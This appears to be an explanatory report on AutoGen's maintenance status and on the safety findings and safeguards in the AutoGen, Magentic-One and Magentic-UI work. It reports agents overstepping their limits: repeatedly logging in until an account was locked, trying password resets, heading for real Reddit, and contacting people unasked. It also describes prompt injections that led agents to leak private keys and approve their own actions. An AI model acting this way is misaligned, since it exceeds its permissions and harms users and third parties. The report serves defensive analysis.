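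The current wording is weaker. Microsoft now states on AutoGen's official repository that the project "is community managed going forward" and that replies to questions may be limited. Contributors may still submit bug fixes, security patches and documentation improvements, but the notice contains no promise that Microsoft will write patches itself.

The repository has changed little since the merger. It had 3,776 commits (recorded sets of changes) in October 2025 and 3,782 in April 2026, according to Morph's copy of it, *microsoft/autogen*. The latest of those six additional commits only updated the maintenance notice. The most recent version in Microsoft's *AutoGen AgentChat* is 0.7.5, dated September 29, 2025.

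Some security work continues. In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) described a flaw in AutoGen Studio that the maintainers had fixed after the company's security researchers reported it. The faulty code had never been in a packaged release, so it affected only developers who built Studio from the repository.

Existing AutoGen systems can keep running because the code is open source and Microsoft has not withdrawn it. They become riskier to run over time, as model providers change their services and researchers find new flaws. Nobody is clearly responsible for updating AutoGen in response, so an organization that depends on it should be ready to write its own patches or move to something else. Microsoft recommends Agent Framework, which it calls AutoGen's successor (Microsoft, 2026), and publishes a migration guide.

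For programs written in the 2023 style, AG2 Classic is the closest substitute. It is AG2's name for the code that came from AutoGen, and according to AG2's *Release History*, it also receives only critical and security fixes. The names of the packages still reflect the split:

| Package | Publisher | What it installs | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| autogen-agentchat | Microsoft | AutoGen's redesigned version | Maintenance mode, community managed |
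| pyautogen | Microsoft | A pointer to autogen-agentchat | Same as autogen-agentchat |
| agent-framework | Microsoft | Microsoft Agent Framework | Active development |
| autogen | AG2 | AG2 Classic, the older design | Critical and security fixes only |
| ag2 | AG2 | AG2's new design, at version 1.3.4 | Active development |

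## What risks did the two reports describe, and how far do their safeguards go?

AutoGen and Magentic-One let agents run code and use websites, so a mistake can delete a file or send a message as well as produce a wrong answer. The AutoGen paper mostly discussed these risks as possibilities. A year later, Magentic-One's researchers had seen agents try several things nobody had asked them to do.

### Warnings in the AutoGen paper

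Wu and colleagues warned that letting agents change outside systems through code or function calls, such as by installing packages, could be risky. In their stock-chart demonstration, the user proxy installed a harmless package. It would also have installed a harmful one if the assistant had named it, unless the person watching objected.

The two reports also described the risk of cascading failures, in which one agent's mistake leads to others. For example, a search agent might give a price in the wrong currency, an analyst agent might base a forecast on it, and a third agent might put the forecast in a report. Microsoft later saw failures spread through a simulated marketplace of agents as quickly as information did. It concluded that one agent's reliability does not predict how a network of agents will behave.

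Long conversations between agents can also become hard to follow. Wu and colleagues wrote that without good tools for tracking and debugging, large systems could produce "incomprehensible, unintelligible chatter among agents". Tracing in version 0.4 helps by recording each message, but a person still has to read the record to follow the conversation.

People might also rely on a system more than its accuracy justifies, so Wu and colleagues recommended telling users clearly what it can and cannot do.

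### From approving every turn to approving none

Wu and colleagues advised developers to start with a person involved in every exchange, even if they want the finished application to run by itself. Setting the user proxy's human_input_mode to "ALWAYS" makes AutoGen ask for input at every turn. Once the application works on a small scale, the developer can consider "NEVER", which lets the agents continue without asking.

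This advice is partly about quality, because a person who sees every turn can find unusual cases, improve the prompts and fix errors. People can also supply missing ideas. In one test, none of the systems compared solved a geometry problem alone, but AutoGen solved it in all three attempts with the help of human hints.

The advice is weaker as a safety rule, because a small trial can easily miss a rare problem. If an agent does something harmful in one run out of 200, 20 supervised runs have about a 90% chance of not showing it. Wu and colleagues left developers to work out how much human involvement each application needs.

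Microsoft's *AutoGen: Responsible AI FAQs* described AutoGen as a research tool and advised against using it in applications without further safety evaluation. It said a person should always help decide how to use a model's output, so developers should not, for example, have AutoGen post text to social media automatically. By default, users could confirm code before it ran. Microsoft also recommended running code in containers and suggested that agents could call functions the developer had already defined instead of writing their own code.

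Microsoft had a "red" agent try to make the standard assistant break its rules. One of 70 attempts (1.4%) produced text that Microsoft's content filters would have flagged, but with so few attempts the true rate could be as high as about 8%. The test also covered only the assistant's text, although many of AutoGen's risks come from its agents' actions.

### A separate agent to check code

The AutoGen paper measured one safeguard, in its version of the supply-chain application OptiGuide. A manager at a coffee company might ask what would happen if supplier 1 could not ship to roastery 2. Three agents handle the question:

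1. The Commander passes the question to the Writer, which writes code to answer it.
2. The Commander sends the code to the Safeguard, which checks for malicious instructions and leaks of information.
3. If the Safeguard approves, the Commander runs the code and the Writer explains the result, for instance that total cost would rise by 10.5%.
4. If the Safeguard objects or the code fails, the Commander returns the problem to the Writer. This can continue until the code works or time runs out.

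Wu and colleagues compared this team with a single agent that both wrote and checked the code. They used 100 coding tasks, half of them safe and half unsafe, and scored each system on how well it spotted unsafe code. Their measure, the F1 score, combines precision (the share of flagged programs that are really unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe programs that the system flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

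A system that flagged every program on this test would have perfect recall but only 50% precision, for an F1 of 0.67. Using a separate Safeguard raised F1 by 8% with GPT-4 and by 35% with GPT-3.5-turbo.

This result is better evidence that a separate check helps, especially with a weaker model, than it is for Wu and colleagues' conclusion that the multi-agent design was necessary. A single-agent program might get much the same benefit by clearing the conversation and then asking the model to check the code.

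Most companies would also see a far smaller share of unsafe code than the test contained. Suppose a checker catches 80% of unsafe programs and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. With half the programs unsafe, as in the test, its F1 would be about 0.84. If only one program in 100 were unsafe, its F1 would fall to about 0.14, because false alarms would outnumber correct flags by about 12 to one. In both cases, a fifth of the unsafe programs would still run.

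### What Magentic-One's agents tried to do

Fourney and colleagues described several incidents from their own work with Magentic-One. The agents were trying to finish their assigned tasks, and no attacker was involved.

| What the agents did | What stopped them |
|---|---|
| Kept trying to log in to a test website after a setup error | The temporary suspension of the account |
| Tried to reset the account's password | Missing access or human observers |
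| Noticed that a test forum was not Reddit and headed for the real site | Network restrictions |
| Accepted cookie notices and terms and conditions without asking anyone | Nothing reported |
| Tried to recruit people by posting on social media, emailing textbook authors and, in one case, drafting a freedom of information request | Missing tools or accounts, or human observers; later, new instructions |

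Fourney and colleagues say the attempts failed because the agents lacked access or human observers stopped them, but it is unclear which reason applies to a particular attempt. The agents did refuse to solve captchas, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors.

The login incident resembles the most common error in Magentic-One's logs, persisting with something that does not work, but here it also locked an account. A student stuck on a textbook question might well email the author, so the agents' attempts to recruit people made some sense, but nobody had given them permission to contact anyone.

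An agent's lack of access is a fragile safeguard, because it disappears as soon as a user connects an email account or saves a password, which many useful tasks require. An agent with its user's email account could have written to the textbook authors before anyone noticed. One that could also open new accounts might, for example, pose as several people to pressure someone who had refused to help. People are also less likely to be watching an agent in an office than in a research project, because office workers use agents partly to avoid watching every step.

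### Measures used and measures proposed

Fourney and colleagues ran every task in a container and used synthetic websites where they could. They chose models with safety training and with filters on prompts and responses, and they monitored the logs during and after each run.

These measures suit experiments better than everyday use. A container protects the user's computer but not the websites the agent can reach from inside it, and tasks such as booking a flight require real websites rather than synthetic ones.

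For wider use, the researchers proposed further measures:

- Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. An agent that compares flight prices needs a browser, but it does not need the user's email or payment card.
- Agents should know which actions are hard to undo, such as deleting files, sending emails and submitting forms. The system should pause and ask a person before it takes one.
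- Tools could check for misspelled web addresses and verify security certificates, to protect agents from phishing (attempts to steal information by posing as someone trustworthy). Developers could also train models on examples of phishing.
- Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system, could find weaknesses before criminals do.
- Alignment research should cover long exchanges. A model that refuses a harmful request may agree to it after a series of smaller ones, and a malicious agent or an accident could produce such a series within a team.

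A pause before irreversible actions would have caught the emails to textbook authors. It might have missed the repeated logins, because each attempt looks harmless and only their number caused the suspension. A limit on repeated attempts would have been more useful for the logins.

### Prompt injection

Fourney and colleagues also expected attackers to use prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material an agent reads so that the agent will follow them. This can work because a language model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page in the same input, and has no fully reliable way to tell which parts to follow.

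Suppose a user asks for a summary of a web page, and the page includes an instruction for AI agents to send the user's files to a stranger. A person would ignore it or become suspicious, but an agent may treat it as part of the task. In Magentic-One, the WebSurfer reports what it finds to the Orchestrator, which also directs the agents that write and run code. If the agents follow a malicious instruction from a web page, they could therefore take actions that the WebSurfer cannot take by itself.

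The Magentic-One paper did not test such attacks. It reports that the WebSurfer agent only occasionally noticed that the test forum was not Reddit, and describes this as a sign that outsiders could fool the agent.

### Magentic-UI asks before it acts

In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) put several of the proposals into practice by adapting Magentic-One into a research prototype that treats the user as another member of the team.

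The Orchestrator first asks the user about anything unclear, then writes a plan that assigns each step to an agent. The user can edit the steps or ask for a different plan, and work begins only after the user accepts a plan. The Orchestrator has to ask again before changing the plan later. The user can also pause the agents at any time and take over the browser.

Before an agent acts, an "action guard" decides whether the user must approve. The developer labels each type of action in advance:

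- If an action is always irreversible, such as uploading a file, the system asks the user.
- If it is never irreversible, such as scrolling, the agent goes ahead.
- If it may be irreversible, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask.

A click can open a menu or place an order, so protection for many important actions depends on that model's judgment. Other safeguards don't depend on it. Users can list the websites the agent may visit, and it needs their approval to go anywhere else, so it would have needed approval before visiting the real Reddit. The browser runs in a container and has none of the user's saved logins.

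Mozannar and colleagues measured the value of human help by testing Magentic-UI on 162 GAIA questions, with a language model playing the user. The agents ran on GPT-4o.

| | Questions answered correctly | Questions on which the agents asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| No user | 30.3% | none |
| Simulated user on a stronger model, o4-mini | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| Simulated user on GPT-4o, with extra information | 51.9% | 10% |

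The extra information included a human-written plan for solving each question. The researchers told the simulated user not to reveal the answer, but it did so in 6% of the tasks where Magentic-UI gave a final answer. On another 18% of the questions, about 29, the simulated user supplied the final answer itself. Correct answers rose by about 35 in total, so much of the gain may have come from the simulated user answering questions rather than guiding the agents.

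Mozannar and colleagues call these results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real people can step in whenever they like. But real people seldom have a written solution available, and they may not pay attention. The experiment measured accuracy, not whether a person would stop a harmful action.

In one study, 12 people each spent an hour with Magentic-UI and ran three tasks at once, including ordering a pizza and comparing the prices of aquarium tickets. Participants wanted to approve payments, but six thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. One noticed that the system was not taking its prices from the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." This is the over-reliance that Wu and colleagues had warned about, and it occurred even though Magentic-UI was designed to encourage checking. People may also start accepting approval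 requests without reading them if the requests are too frequent.

Mozannar and colleagues then tested Magentic-UI's security with 24 scenarios, including requests for private login keys, fake browser updates and prompt injections. None of the attacks worked with the default settings. With the safeguards switched off, GPT-4o still resisted attempts to trick it with fake messages, but prompt injections succeeded. The agents disclosed private keys, searched email for one-time login codes and logged in to Magentic-UI's own interface to approve their own actions.

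The approvals, containers and separate browser therefore provided protection that the model could not. They also limit what the system can do. Mozannar and colleagues advise users not to log in to websites through the agent, yet many everyday tasks require a login. Microsoft wrote the scenarios for its own product, so independent security tests of AutoGen-based teams deserve more weight.

### Approval in Microsoft's newer software

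Because AutoGen is in maintenance mode, Microsoft's newer safeguards are in other products. In Microsoft Agent Framework, a developer can require approval for a particular tool, according to Microsoft's *Using function tools with human in the loop approvals*. When an agent tries to use that tool, the run stops and returns the function's name and the details of the request. If the tool sends email, for example, the user could see the recipient and the message before deciding whether to approve it.

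This is more predictable than Magentic-UI's action guard, since it doesn't rely on a model to judge when approval is needed. It is also less selective: if an email tool requires approval, someone must approve a note to a colleague as well as a message to every customer. The agent can use a tool without approval unless the developer requires it. A comment in Microsoft's sample code recommends the setting "always_require" for real applications.

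Microsoft says all of the framework's team arrangements can pause for human input. In the Magentic arrangement, which is based on Magentic-One, users can revise or approve the manager's plan before work starts, but only if the developer turns this option on. Magentic-UI required users to accept the plan by default. Microsoft also cautions that nobody has tested the Magentic arrangement's performance outside the original Magentic-One design. A developer who adds an agent with access to email or payments cannot assume that the 2024 results still apply.

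Microsoft's *MagenticLite* describes a finished application that succeeds Magentic-UI and uses smaller models. The application asks for the user's approval before critical actions, and the user can take over at any point. Its browser runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that generally provides stronger isolation than a container. This protects the user's files, but an email or a payment still takes effect outside the virtual machine, so the user has to catch a mistaken one before approving it.
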